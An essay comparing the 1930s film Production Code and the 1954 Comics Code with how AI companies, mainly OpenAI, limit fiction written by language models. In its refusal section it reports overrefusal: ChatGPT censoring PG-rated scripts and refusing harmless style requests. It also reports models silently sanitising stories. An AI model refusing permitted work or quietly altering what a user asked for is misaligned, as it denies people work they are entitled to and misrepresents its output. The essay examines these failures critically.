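# What the film and comics codes predict about AI models and creative writing

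## The film code, the comics code and safety-tuned language models

The Production Code was a set of moral rules that the major American film studios adopted in 1930, enforced strictly from 1934 and replaced with ratings in 1968. It is also known as the Hays Code, after Will Hays, the head of the studios' trade association. The Comics Code was a similar set of rules that American comics publishers adopted in October 1954; the last of them dropped it in 2011. Both codes limited what a story could depict, and both industries wrote their own rules under threat of harsher government restrictions. Companies that build AI language models now limit what their products will write, including fiction, and the two older codes may show how such limits affect stories over time.

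### How the film studios came to censor themselves

American cities and states censored films well before Hollywood did. Chicago passed the first ordinance in 1907, and Pennsylvania, Kansas, Ohio and Maryland set up state censor boards between 1911 and 1916. Ohio's law required distributors to submit each film to a board and pay a fee before any cinema could show it. The board could approve only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character".

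Mutual Film, a distributor, argued in court that, among other things, the law breached the guarantee of free speech in Ohio's constitution, and that words like "moral" and "harmless" let the censors follow their whims. The US Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 23 February 1915. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio*, Justice Joseph McKenna wrote for the Court that showing films was "a business pure and simple, originated and conducted for profit", and not part of the press. He thought films were more dangerous because they were attractive and drew children as well as adults. He answered the complaint about vague wording by saying that general terms "get precision from the sense and experience of men". The speech ruling concerned Ohio's constitution, not the First Amendment, but in practice it meant that states could censor films before release. Historians usually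 describe it as the decision that left films without constitutional protection.

More censorship looked likely after the First World War. In 1921, legislators in thirty-seven states introduced nearly a hundred censorship bills, according to American Heritage's *Hollywood Cleans Up Its Act*. In 1922 the studios responded by forming a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and hired Hays, then postmaster general and a former chairman of the Republican National Committee, to run it. Hays stopped the spread of state censorship boards but could not get rid of the existing ones in seven states. Many cities also had their own boards. According to the film historian Richard Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, more than 60 per cent of domestic film sales were in places where an official could cut or ban a picture.

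The studios feared antitrust law more than censorship. The largest companies made films, distributed them and owned many of the best cinemas, so a strict application of the law could have broken them up. Maltby argues that the association steered disputes towards morals because conceding on what films showed carried less economic risk for the studios than conceding on who owned the cinemas. Hays had his staff vet books and plays from 1924, and in 1927 he issued a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" that a producers' committee had compiled from the cuts that state and foreign censors were already making. However, his staff could only advise.

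Advice seemed inadequate once films had sound. A local censor could cut a scene from a silent film without much harm to the rest, but the same cut in an early talking picture put the dialogue out of sync with the picture. A producer who misjudged the censors risked an unusable print, so producers began to ask for firmer guidance before filming. Two drafts competed. Irving Thalberg, MGM's production chief, held that films reflected their audience's morals and did not shape them, and he wanted little more than the existing list. Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest whom the Catholic trade publisher Martin Quigley had recruited, wanted films to teach right principles. The association published a compromise on 31 March 1930. It kept the Catholic role in the drafting secret and let a jury of studio production heads settle disputed cases.

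Over the next four years, the association's reviewers pressed for changes to films, the submission of scripts became compulsory in September 1931, and standards tightened, with some exceptions. Maltby and his colleague Ruth Vasey therefore reject the label "pre-Code", which fans and critics often give to films of this period and which suggests that the studios ignored the rules they had signed. Their online history of the association, hosted by Flinders University, draws on its surviving files. The industry's critics tightened their own standards faster, and by the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation. Within months, people in the business feared that the whole industry was close to bankruptcy.

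Catholics pushed the association into strict enforcement, and some of the pressure came from inside the association itself. Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist on Hays's staff, was in effect running the script-review office from August 1933, while writing constantly to Quigley and to sympathetic priests about how the bishops might frighten the producers. The bishops formed a film committee that November and in April 1934 announced the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from films that offended "decency and Christian morality". American Heritage gives an estimate of seven to nine million signers. The only sizeable boycott was in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros., the most stubborn of the studios, owned many cinemas. Takings there reportedly fell by 40 per cent.

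In June the association's board gave in. It renamed the review office the Production Code Administration (PCA), put Breen in charge, abolished the producers' jury and agreed that no member company would release a film without the office's seal. At the bishops' request it added a fine of $25,000, which it never tried to collect.

Maltby argues from the correspondence that a handful of insiders planned the campaign to get the existing rules enforced through the existing office. In his account, Breen had won over most of the studios by March, and Hays let the Catholics look like victors because their victory helped him outflank the people who wanted federal regulation. The letters support Maltby, although popular accounts describe a public revolt that forced a defiant industry to comply. If he is right, the pressure on the studios was real, but their own trade body also found it useful.

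### How the comics publishers followed

The modern comic book format dates from 1935. Average monthly circulation rose from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953, and most copies cost ten cents. The Chicago newspaper writer Sterling North called comics a national disgrace in 1940, and during that decade youth groups in some towns bought up the local stock and burned it, according to *History of Comics Censorship, Part 1*, by the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund (CBLDF), an advocacy group for the medium. By 1948 several communities had passed ordinances against selling crime and horror comics to minors.

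Some of the publishers tried a six-point code with a seal that same year, but it failed. Only twelve major publishers joined, who together published about a third of the comics on sale, and members kept resigning. By 1950 their association had stopped reviewing anything, though the remaining members still printed the seal on their covers.

The Senate took up comics in 1954 as part of an inquiry into juvenile delinquency. Its subcommittee held hearings in New York on 21 and 22 April and again on 4 June. The best-remembered witness is Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist and the author of *Seduction of the Innocent*, who told the senators that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry". *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) notes that most other experts did not consider comics a significant cause of delinquency. William Gaines, a publisher of horror comics who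 had volunteered to testify, did the industry more damage than Wertham. He said that his only limit was good taste. Senator Estes Kefauver then showed him one of his own covers, which pictured a man with a bloody axe holding up a woman's severed head, and asked whether it was in good taste. Gaines said that it was, for a horror comic. The exchange was on the front page of the *New York Times* the next morning.

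The publishers formed a new association and adopted the Comics Code on 26 October 1954, before the senators issued their findings. They hired Charles Murphy, a former New York magistrate, to run the association's review office, the Comics Code Authority (CCA). His staff checked comics before printing, and most distributors refused to carry a comic without the office's seal.

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee's report, *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency*, came out on 14 March 1955, more than four months after the code. The senators rejected "all suggestions of governmental censorship" as out of keeping with a free press. They also had a practical objection, based on Canada's experience. Parliament there outlawed crime comics in 1949, and within a year or so the comics had almost vanished from the newsstands, but sex and romance magazines took their place and the crime comics later came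 back. The senators therefore left regulation to the industry, and they wanted publishers to drop anything potentially harmful without waiting for proof. They added that if self-regulation did not succeed, "other ways and means" would have to be found, so publishers could reasonably have read the rejection of censorship as conditional.

State legislators were less willing to wait. Connecticut banned the sale of crime and horror comics to anyone under eighteen, and New York passed a law in 1955 that carried up to a year in jail. The historian David Hajdu, whom CBLDF quotes, counts more than a hundred state and municipal bills to ban or limit comics. The comics code did not prevent state laws, just as Hays's rules had never replaced the state film boards. Both industries regulated themselves and still faced legal restriction, which was much less protection than they had hoped for.

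The legal threat was weaker for comics than for film, though. The film studios had McKenna's ruling against them, but comics were print, and the senators acknowledged from the first day of the hearings that freedom of the press limited what they could do. The publishers censored themselves even though the federal government had no clear power to censor them. They seem to have been responding mainly to public anger and nervous distributors.

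### What a safety-tuned language model is

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous quantity of writing. The program predicts the next fragment of a text, and a training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the correct prediction more likely. After enough repetitions, the program can produce fluent prose on almost any subject, including cruel and obscene ones. The developer then trains it further to turn it into a product. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it fine-tunes its models on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant.

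Safety tuning is part of this later training. In a typical version, trainers give the model requests that touch on material the company wants to limit. People or another model score the answers, and the procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A company may also run a classifier, a separate program that scores a request or an answer and can block it. The training only makes the model tend to answer as intended, so it can be looser than the company wanted on one request and stricter on the next. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" its guidance.

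The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, is unusually frank about the company's motives. The version of 27 October 2025 opens with three goals: to put useful models in people's hands, to prevent serious harm to users and others, and to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". The second goal covers dangers well outside storytelling, such as help with building biological weapons. Hays would have understood the third, since most of his job was protecting the studios' licence to operate. It gives a company a reason to limit a lurid story that injures nobody but would look bad in a newspaper.

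One should not read too much into the phrase, because OpenAI states it as a goal for the whole document, does not connect it with fiction, and commits a few paragraphs later to maximising users' freedom as far as is "safe and feasible". OpenAI has also since reorganised its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

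### Refusal, overrefusal and sanitisation

A refusal is when a model declines to do all or part of what the user asked. In an audit that The Next Web (2026) reported in July, ChatGPT refused to imitate the style of living authors and steered the user towards something else. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, gave political requests to a range of models. Some of the refusals were very short and had no explanation, while others cited law, policy or safety.

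An overrefusal is a refusal of a request that the maker's own policy permits, or that is harmless on any reasonable reading. For example, in a 2024 paper, researchers from Penn Engineering and two other institutions found that ChatGPT's content moderation censored even some PG-rated scripts, which most American parents would let a child watch. Identifying an overrefusal requires knowing what the company meant to refuse. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier version, OpenAI described the section on limits as covering all the reasons for which it intends its models to refuse. A refusal that fits none of those reasons is therefore a mistake by OpenAI's own standard.

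A model sanitises a story by writing it with less conflict, cruelty, sex or moral ambiguity than the user asked for, without mentioning the change. For example, a user might ask for a story about a swindler who ruins a family and enjoys the money, and get one in which he repents on the last page. The user may not notice the change, or may put it down to bad writing. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists who worked with OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 3, describes something similar. It concluded that the systems were "straightening-out" bodies, sex and radical politics. Its evidence is the artists' experiences, and it covers pictures as well as words, so it is only suggestive about fiction.

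Refusals are fairly easy to count. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) tested six models with questions about restricted books and used keyword searches to label refusals, warnings and hedging in the replies. A manual check of a tenth of the replies found that the labels were 94 per cent accurate. Sanitisation is much harder to study, because a keyword search can find an apology or a content warning but not a villain who has been made less menacing.

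### Fortnow's comparison, and what two cases can predict

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow compared AI alignment to the comics code in *Comic Book Alignment* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values and intentions that people want it to have. It reminded Fortnow of the CCA, through which comics companies policed themselves by the values of the time to keep the government away. He had read comics in the 1970s, found most of them bland and given up by high school. In college in the 1980s, a friend showed him series such as *Watchmen*, which were published without the CCA's seal, and he began reading comics voraciously. He concluded that if you enforce a collection of values, "you will get blander, less interesting output". He acknowledged that comics writers and language models were not a direct parallel, and he did not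 oppose all alignment, but he wanted people to realise that they would lose something by it.

This is thin evidence. Fortnow read the bland comics as a boy and the good ones as a student, so he had changed along with the rules. A commenter on the post quoted Stan Lee, Marvel's best-known writer, who did not think he would have done his stories any differently without a code. Lee may not be the best judge of that, since he spent much of his career under the rules. Still, people can check the claim against what happened to films and comics, and against what models write before and after safety tuning.

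This history supports only loose predictions. It offers two cases, both American, and the codes arose within twenty-five years of each other. They were probably not independent, since the failed comics code of 1948 warned against throwing "sympathy" against the law, in language close to the film code's. Two such cases can suggest a tendency but can't establish a general law or a rate, and they don't show what an industry would do in a country with different courts or fewer organised churches.

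The senators of 1955 had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. One comics code had failed and another had just begun, so they asked what the first had lacked. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's report, they concluded that a code needs clear rules, a public that knows about the seal and buys by it, enough participating publishers for the seal to mean something, and reviewers who are independent of the people they review. They declined to forecast how the new code would fare because it was too new to judge. Their conclusion was in effect a conditional claim that a code will probably fail without these features and may hold with them. That claim can be applied to another industry if one first checks the conditions there.

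The film and comics industries each had a shared code and a seal, but AI companies have no common rule about fiction. The Next Web reported that in the audit of living authors' styles, ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity refused, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied with caveats about originality, and Google's Gemini complied without them. A film producer without a seal had few cinemas to turn to, but a writer refused by one model can try another. Predictions that depend on one body controlling the whole industry should therefore carry over badly to language models, though those that depend on a company's fear for its reputation are more likely to hold.

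## What the rules allow a story to depict

A novelist can depict a bank robbery, endorse it by leading readers to think the robbers were right, or give instruction by describing the drilling of the safe so exactly that a reader could repeat it. One scene can do all three, but a censor can allow some and forbid the rest. The film studios worried most about endorsement. The comics publishers shared that worry and also banned whole kinds of scenes and endings. OpenAI's rules restrict instruction most.

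Endorsement is the hardest to judge because a reviewer has to guess whether an audience will side with a thief, but can point to a drawing of a vampire or a list of chemicals.

### The Production Code

The studios' 1930 rules exist in a long version and a short one. *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930* gives the long version, which reads like a treatise on morals and drama. *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)* (Hayes, 2009) combines the short version with its later amendments and their dates.

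The short text opens with three general principles. Films must not lower the moral standards of the people who see them. They must present "correct standards of life", as far as drama and entertainment allow, and they must not ridicule the law or create sympathy for breaking it. The drafters drew from the first principle the rule that "the sympathy of the audience shall never be thrown to the side of crime", wrongdoing, evil or sin.

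The film code allowed evil as a subject. The reasons attached to its rules called sin and evil "valid dramatic material" and distinguished the sinner from the sin. An audience could pity a murderer or understand why he killed, as long as it did not come to approve of the killing.

The drafters also sorted wrongs by their appeal. They thought murder, cruelty and most theft naturally repelled people and so could be depicted with less care, though too many murders might harden the young. They thought adultery, banditry, organised crime and revenge attracted people and so needed a great deal of care.

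Producers could show a robbery but not how to carry one out. The code applied this rule to safe-cracking, arson, smuggling and the dynamiting of trains. The aim, according to the long text, was to keep films from serving as a "school in crime methods". Films could not show brutal killings in detail. They also could not justify revenge in modern times, although a film set in a place without law had more freedom to do so.

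The rules on crime grew more specific as gangster films multiplied. In December 1938 the association's board ratified a list of special regulations. Films could not show machine guns in criminals' hands or include the sound of one fired off screen. They also could not show new tricks for hiding a gun, or a police officer dying at a criminal's hands. In 1951 the board relaxed the rule on police deaths to allow those that the plot absolutely required.

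The studios promised to uphold "the sanctity of the institution of marriage and the home" when their films dealt with sex. Adultery could be part of a plot if the film did not treat it explicitly, justify it or make it attractive. A film could suggest a seduction or a rape, but only where the plot needed it and never in a comedy. Clauses like these allowed films to include a subject but restricted how they could treat it.

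The code banned a few subjects altogether. It forbade "sex perversion or any inference to it", a phrase that covered homosexuality, and sexual relationships between white and black people, which it called miscegenation. It also banned white slavery, meaning forced prostitution, and the illegal drug trade. A screenwriter could not show these subjects even to condemn them. The clauses on homosexuality and race excluded people as well as plots. The studios dropped the racial ban in December 1956, and in October 1961 they replaced the ban on "sex perversion" with a call for "restraint and care".

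The film code sometimes became stricter over time. The studios allowed films about the drug trade in September 1946, as long as they did not make viewers curious about drugs, but restored the complete ban in March 1951. In 1956 they replaced the ban with a list of conditions. For example, a film could not suggest that an addict could easily quit.

The drafters protected institutions by protecting the characters who represented them. No film could ridicule a religious faith, and no minister of religion could be a villain or a comic figure. The long text did not deny that bad ministers existed, but its drafters feared that contempt for one minister would spread to religion in general. They were a little less strict about the law. A film could show one unjust court or a corrupt official, provided that it portrayed the court system as a whole favorably.

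Some of the rules were more about business than morals. In November 1939 the studios adopted a list of banned expressions that ranged from "whore" to "nerts" and "hold your hat". A second list covered ethnic slurs, which filmmakers were to leave out because they offended cinema-goers, particularly abroad. A third covered words that government censors always cut.

### Compensating moral values

Film censors required stories to have "compensating moral values", meaning that punishment, remorse or a voice for good had to balance any wrongdoing. The phrase does not appear in the code, but the requirement is based on the reasons behind the code's general principles. These allowed a film to present evil if it did not make evil alluring and if the audience felt sure throughout "that evil is wrong and good is right".

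The code contains no general rule that crime must not pay, though people often sum it up that way. The long version states that "Crime need not always be punished", as long as the audience knows that it is wrong. The short version leaves that sentence out but does not require punishment either. Later rules required it in narrow cases. The 1938 regulations did so for kidnappers, and an amendment of December 1947 did so for films based on the life of a notorious recent criminal.

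The drafters did not think punishment was enough. They warned that a film could make a sin so attractive that viewers would forget the condemnation at the end and remember only the pleasure. By that standard, a film that glamorized a gangster for ninety minutes and had him shot at the end should have failed. Punishment still became the usual form of compensation, probably because someone reading a script can tell whether the killer dies but not how an audience will feel about him.

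### The Comics Code

The comics publishers borrowed heavily from the film code. History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil* reproduces their code of October 1954, which repeats the film code's ban on "sex perversion" and its language about "the lower and baser emotions". The clauses on concealed weapons, policemen's deaths and the profits of kidnapping closely follow the 1938 film regulations.

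When the comics publishers borrowed a rule from the film code, they usually made it stricter. Films could suggest a rape, but comics could neither show nor suggest one. A film could make viewers pity a murderer, but the comics code prohibited presenting crime in a way that created "sympathy for the criminal". Comics could never present policemen, judges, government officials or "respected institutions" in a way that created disrespect for authority, even if the story showed only a single bad court or official. But the publishers only discouraged depicting the killing of police officers, and they did not copy the film clause on interracial relationships. They prohibited ridiculing or attacking any religious or racial group.

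The comics code's largest change was to endings. It required that "in every instance good shall triumph over evil" and that the criminal be punished. This turned the film censors' idea of moral balance into a fixed outcome. A writer could no longer argue that a story condemned a crime by other means, such as the killer's shame or the grief of the victim's family. Stories could include evil only where the publisher intended to illustrate a moral issue.

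The rules were hardest on horror comics. No title could contain the word "horror" or "terror". The word "crime" could not appear alone on a cover, and its letters could not be much larger than those of the rest of the title. The publishers also banned vampires, werewolves, ghouls, cannibals and the walking dead, along with "all scenes of horror". The film code had no such ban, so studios could show monsters if they treated them with restraint. Universal released *The Wolf Man* under that code in 1941.

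The publishers were also thinking of younger readers. They discouraged too much slang, asked for good grammar where possible, and required stories to foster respect for parents. They refused advertisements for liquor, fireworks, knives and realistic toy guns. A final clause prohibited anything "contrary to the spirit and intent of the code" that violated good taste or decency, even if no other clause mentioned it.

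### OpenAI's rules on fiction

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each set their own policies, which differ in method as well as in detail. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. When a story is cruel or its narrator is wicked, a model trained on a document like Anthropic's presumably has to decide more for itself.

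Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes OpenAI's rules as of February 2025, which sort limited content into three classes. Prohibited content is sexual material involving minors, which models must not produce in any context. Restricted content includes dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon, and private personal data. Models may rework restricted content that a user supplies but may not add to it. Sensitive content includes erotica and gore, which models may write in suitable contexts.

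The main exception for creative work is in the edition of 27 October 2025, under which OpenAI does not let its models write erotica, extreme gore, or scenes of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in a scientific, historical, journalistic or artistic setting, or another setting "where sensitive content is appropriate". The last condition is close to circular, because it permits sensitive content where sensitive content is appropriate. The film code's test of whether the plot needed the scene was also vague, but it gave a screenwriter something to argue about.

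One of OpenAI's examples suggests that the exception is narrow. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. In the approved reply, the model says it can't write sexually explicit material and then offers a story without graphic detail. A short story is artistic in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI must mean something more by "artistic," but the rule does not define the term.

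OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. OpenAI can vary a "system" rule between products or groups of users, but developers and users can't change it. Defaults rank below both, and developers or users can change them, sometimes implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. Joseph Breen's reviewers couldn't make a similar exception to the film code's ban on "nerts". The rule on erotica and gore is at system level, so OpenAI could relax it for adults without changing the root rules. In 2025 it was exploring a "grown-up mode".

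The root rules on hatred and extremism deal with endorsement. Models must not produce content that demeans people for their race, religion, sexual orientation or other protected characteristics, and must not praise or aid violent extremist movements. They may depict hateful material "from an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or educational contexts, but the rules don't list fiction among these. A novelist who wants a persuasive recruiter for a terrorist group, or a bigot who talks as bigots do, needs a voice that is far from objective. A sensible reader would probably count a serious novel as critical, but OpenAI leaves that to the model's judgement.

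The rules cover instruction in more detail. Models must not give guidance or actionable steps to a user who asks for help with a crime, and they should refuse anyone who reveals a criminal purpose, even if they would give the same information to someone else. In OpenAI's example, a model should refuse to calculate the volume of a sphere for a user who wants to build a spherical bomb, but should answer a user who simply asks for the volume. The rule therefore depends on the user's purpose, not a character's. The drafters of the film code could not distinguish between viewers by purpose, so they kept criminal methods from everyone.

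The transformation rule follows from the same concern. A model may translate, summarise or correct text a user has pasted in, even if it would not be allowed to write that text itself. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so reworking it adds little risk. The model must not fill gaps or refine dangerous details. A writer could use the rule to have a model polish a violent or sexual scene from a draft, but not to have it write the next scene.

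The rules can also depend on a user's age. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), its models should refuse to take part in "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay" with them. The film code's drafters had wanted a similar distinction. They wrote in 1930 that cinemas drew every sort of person at once, which made it hard to produce films for adults only, and that special adult theatres might provide an outlet. An AI company that knows its users' ages can apply different rules to an adult and a teenager who ask for the same story.

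OpenAI amended the October 2025 edition in December 2025 and August 2026, before the reorganisation of October 2026. Mowshowitz found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most rules remain defaults and that firm limits apply only where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists new guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what a user intends. This could help a novelist whose earlier chats make the purpose of a grim scene clear. Neither news account mentions a change to the rules on fiction. The 2025 provisions probably survive in substance, although a short news summary could easily miss a reworded clause.

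### A murderer who goes free

Suppose a nurse poisons the landlord who cheated her father out of his house. She narrates the story, explains how she did it, wins the audience's sympathy and gets away with it.

Under the long film text of 1930, the nurse could go free, because the drafters allowed pity for a murderer and did not insist on punishment. Her narration is the bigger problem, because if hers is the only voice and she thinks she did right, nobody in the film tells the audience otherwise. The drafters ruled out plots that left right and wrong "in doubt or fogged". They also forbade a hero to take justice into his own hands in a way that made the killing seem justified. A screenwriter could have kept the escape and added a friend who was horrified by the murder, or let the nurse's own account reveal that she had done wrong. It was a matter of judgement whether either change made the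 wrong clear enough.

The short text did not prohibit the same ending, but its other rules made it difficult. It forbade sympathy with a criminal "as against those who punish him". Films about an escape usually depend on the audience hoping for it, so once a detective appeared, the film would have risked breaking this rule. The ban on justifying revenge also applied, and Breen's office would have looked for compensating moral values. She could not have explained her method in any detail. For some years after 1939 she might not even have been able to name the poison, because the names of poisons were on the studios' list of words that American censor boards always cut.

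The comics code forbade the story outright. It required the nurse to be punished, and the publishers' ban on sympathy for criminals ruled out both the narrator and the ending. A writer could have kept the poisoning by making it sordid, leaving out any unusual method and having the police catch her, but little of the original story would have remained.

OpenAI's rules allow most of this story. The provisions on violence, crime and hatred don't require the nurse to feel remorse or the police to find her, and a poisoning needs little gore. The story would conflict with the root rule on hatred if she had chosen the landlord for his religion and the narration invited readers to approve. Otherwise the difficulty is in explaining how she did it. A model can write that she stirred something into his tea and watched him drink it. It should not supply a real dose and a way of obtaining the poison undetected,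 because those details would work just as well outside the story. Much ordinary crime-novel detail, such as the name of a drug or its first symptoms, falls between these two cases, and the model has to judge how much of it would help a real poisoner.

The answer also depends on who is asking and what they bring. A user who mentions wanting to poison their own landlord should get a refusal, and so should a fifteen-year-old who wants to play the nurse in an immersive, violent roleplay. If a novelist pastes in a finished chapter, the model can correct its grammar, including in the passages about poison, but should not correct a wrong dose.

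## How the rules are enforced, from script review to model training

A studio in the late 1930s would have sent a screenwriter's script to Joseph Breen's office and negotiated whether the poisoner could go free, because the code alone did not settle the question. A comics writer's pages went to a reviewer who had less reason to negotiate. A novelist who asks a language model for the same story deals with no reviewer, because the company has trained its rules into the model and put automatic filters around it.

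### Film: the letter, the meeting and the seal

A studio sent its script to the Production Code Administration (PCA) before filming. Breen's staff had seventy-two hours to comment and replied with a letter listing their objections. The studio then revised the script, argued, or did both. When the film was finished, the staff watched it and granted or refused the seal.

Only the last step, the review of the finished film, was binding. The PCA had no power to forbid a script, so everything it wrote before then was formally advice, though Breen seldom phrased it that way. He told Jack Warner that the story of *Each Dawn I Die*, a prison film, was "thoroughly and completely unacceptable". Maltby reads this as an opening bid in a negotiation, and Warner Bros. released the film in 1939. The studios bargained too. Writers left in lines they expected to lose, hoping to save others. Hal Wallis, Warner's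 head of production, complained in 1937 of "silly letters from the Breen office" and thought the studio should invite Breen's people to a meeting and talk them out of their objections.

A letter Breen wrote to Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, on 24 August 1939 shows the routine. It concerned the script for what became *His Girl Friday*, a remake of the newspaper comedy *The Front Page*. Breen found the script mostly acceptable. For his own part, he wanted only to remove the word "lousy" and any suggestion that the character Mollie Malloy was a prostitute.

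The rest of Breen's advice was about other censors' rules. He warned that British censors would not pass a film with an insane character. States and countries without the death penalty nearly always cut gallows scenes, so he advised Columbia to film a "protection shot" to use instead. He also said censor boards would probably cut some dialogue about doing away with the profit system. In a separate letter, Breen worried that the story might offend newspapermen. No clause in the code protected them, but newspaper publishers and editors had complained about earlier films, and Hays's association did not want another quarrel with the press.

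Five days later Breen met the producer, Sam Briskin, and the director, Howard Hawks. They agreed to make the condemned man "a confused soul" and not a lunatic, and to cut the drunken reporters from the story. Maltby considers this unremarkable, which makes it a useful example. Breen had given Columbia a moral ruling, a forecast about foreign censors and some public relations advice, but only the ruling was formally grounds for denying the studio its seal.

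Studios had good reason to settle such things early. In June 1934, just before the seal was introduced, Breen rejected a finished Mae West film, *It Ain't No Sin*. Paramount re-edited it within four days and Breen was ready to approve it, but New York's state censors turned it down. After Paramount reworked it again, it received a seal in mid-August as *Belle of the Nineties*.

The $25,000 fine did little to make the studios obey. Maltby calls it window dressing and thinks that trying to collect it would probably have broken the antitrust laws. The effective sanction was the member companies' promise not to release a film without a seal, because those companies also owned the most important cinemas. When the Supreme Court ruled on their holdings in 1948, it recorded that the five largest had an interest in only about a sixth of American cinemas, but that at least 70 per cent of the first-run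 cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people were affiliated with them. A producer without a seal could still look for an independent cinema, but would miss most of the big-city cinemas where new films opened.

This arrangement was legally risky. In July 1938 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit alleging, among other things, that the major studios used the code to censor the whole industry. On that view, the code also held back smaller companies that might have competed by taking on controversial subjects. At about the same time, Hays's assistant, Francis Harmon, was investigating the PCA's jurisdiction. Breen's letters had for years blurred the difference between the office's rulings under the code and its advice, and Harmon urged the office to distinguish them.

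### Comics: review before printing

Comics publishers submitted their original artwork to the Comics Code Authority (CCA), where Charles Murphy and five reviewers checked it and suggested changes. They microfilmed each approved page and compared it with the printed comic some months later. *'Operation Clean-Up' and After*, a history of how the comics controversy ended, reports that by late December 1954, less than three months after Murphy started work, his staff had reviewed 400 issues and rejected 126 stories, and publishers had replaced 5,656 panels, about fourteen an issue. The reviewers most often wanted women drawn differently, in what Murphy called "the Dior look". According to ComicsAlliance, they also had artists raise necklines, make faces less gruesome and erase weapons from fight scenes.

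Even close reading like this missed things. At a New York legislative hearing in February 1955, Fredric Wertham waved a bullwhip and a throwing knife he had ordered through an advertisement in an approved comic. Murphy had rejected other advertisements for whips, but these goods came from a catalogue that forty-seven comics advertised. Murphy cancelled the advertisements and called them an oversight.

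Distributors refused to carry comics from William Gaines's company without the seal, although the association's president, John Goldwater of Archie Comics, maintained that they would not block such comics because doing so might be illegal. Gaines had already cancelled his horror and crime titles in September 1954, and he sent distributors a questionnaire attacking the code, but they still refused. Near the end of the year he gave in, saying he had to choose between closing his offices and joining "this censorship body".

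Dell, the largest comics publisher, never joined the association. It sold 435 million comics in 1953, 40 million more than the year before. Most were for all ages, and many used characters licensed from film studios, such as Donald Duck. Goldwater praised Dell's comics as wholesome but accused the company of "shirking its public responsibility". George Delacorte, Dell's publisher, replied that the association regulated questionable comics when it should have eliminated them, and that he would not lend Dell's name to less worthy publishers. Dell prospered without the seal, and in 1960 its Disney titles were still among the best-selling comics in the country.

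Distributors therefore applied the rule unevenly. They required the seal from publishers they were nervous about, but they seem to have accepted Dell's reputation in its place. Turning Dell away would also have lost them a great deal of money, which probably influenced their decision.

### Models: from written policy to trained behaviour

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes how OpenAI trains a model to follow a policy. It sorts safety-related requests into categories such as erotic content, privacy and illicit wrongdoing, each with a written policy on what an answer may contain.

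To make training examples, the developers attach the policy to a request and have a model reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy text and train the new model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The new model learns to respond roughly as if it had read the policy, even though the prompt doesn't include it.

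Ratings come next. The model answers more requests, and two further models score each answer between 0 and 1, one for safety under the policy and one for helpfulness. The training procedure multiplies the scores,

reward = helpfulness × safety,

and adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. Suppose a fully useful answer breaks the policy badly. It earns 1 × 0, or nothing. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe answer that gives the user part of what they wanted might earn 0.6, and the training would favour it over both.

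OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons a trained model can depart from the policy. Training can lag behind a change in the rules, it can teach something nobody intended, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then go wrong on an unfamiliar request. Breen's staff misjudged scripts too, but they could reread the code.

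Companies add other controls when people use a model. A developer can place standing instructions, called a system message, ahead of a conversation. A homework service for children might use one to rule out violence that the same model would write for an adult novelist elsewhere. Classifiers can also check what the user sends and what the model returns. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a companion post to the paper, includes such filters among the layers around GPT-5.

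A traditional classifier learns its rule from labelled examples, so changing the rule means retraining it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a newer type that reads a developer's written policy each time it runs, so the developer can change the policy at any time. It can classify a user's message, an answer or a whole chat. Of these tools, it is the most similar to a CCA reviewer checking a comic against the written code.

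### OpenAI's move to safe completions

Until 2025 OpenAI trained its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical figures about igniting pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the first, which read like an engineering exercise. It refused the second, which began more alarmingly by asking how to light a pyrogen at a distance, although answering it would have been no more dangerous.

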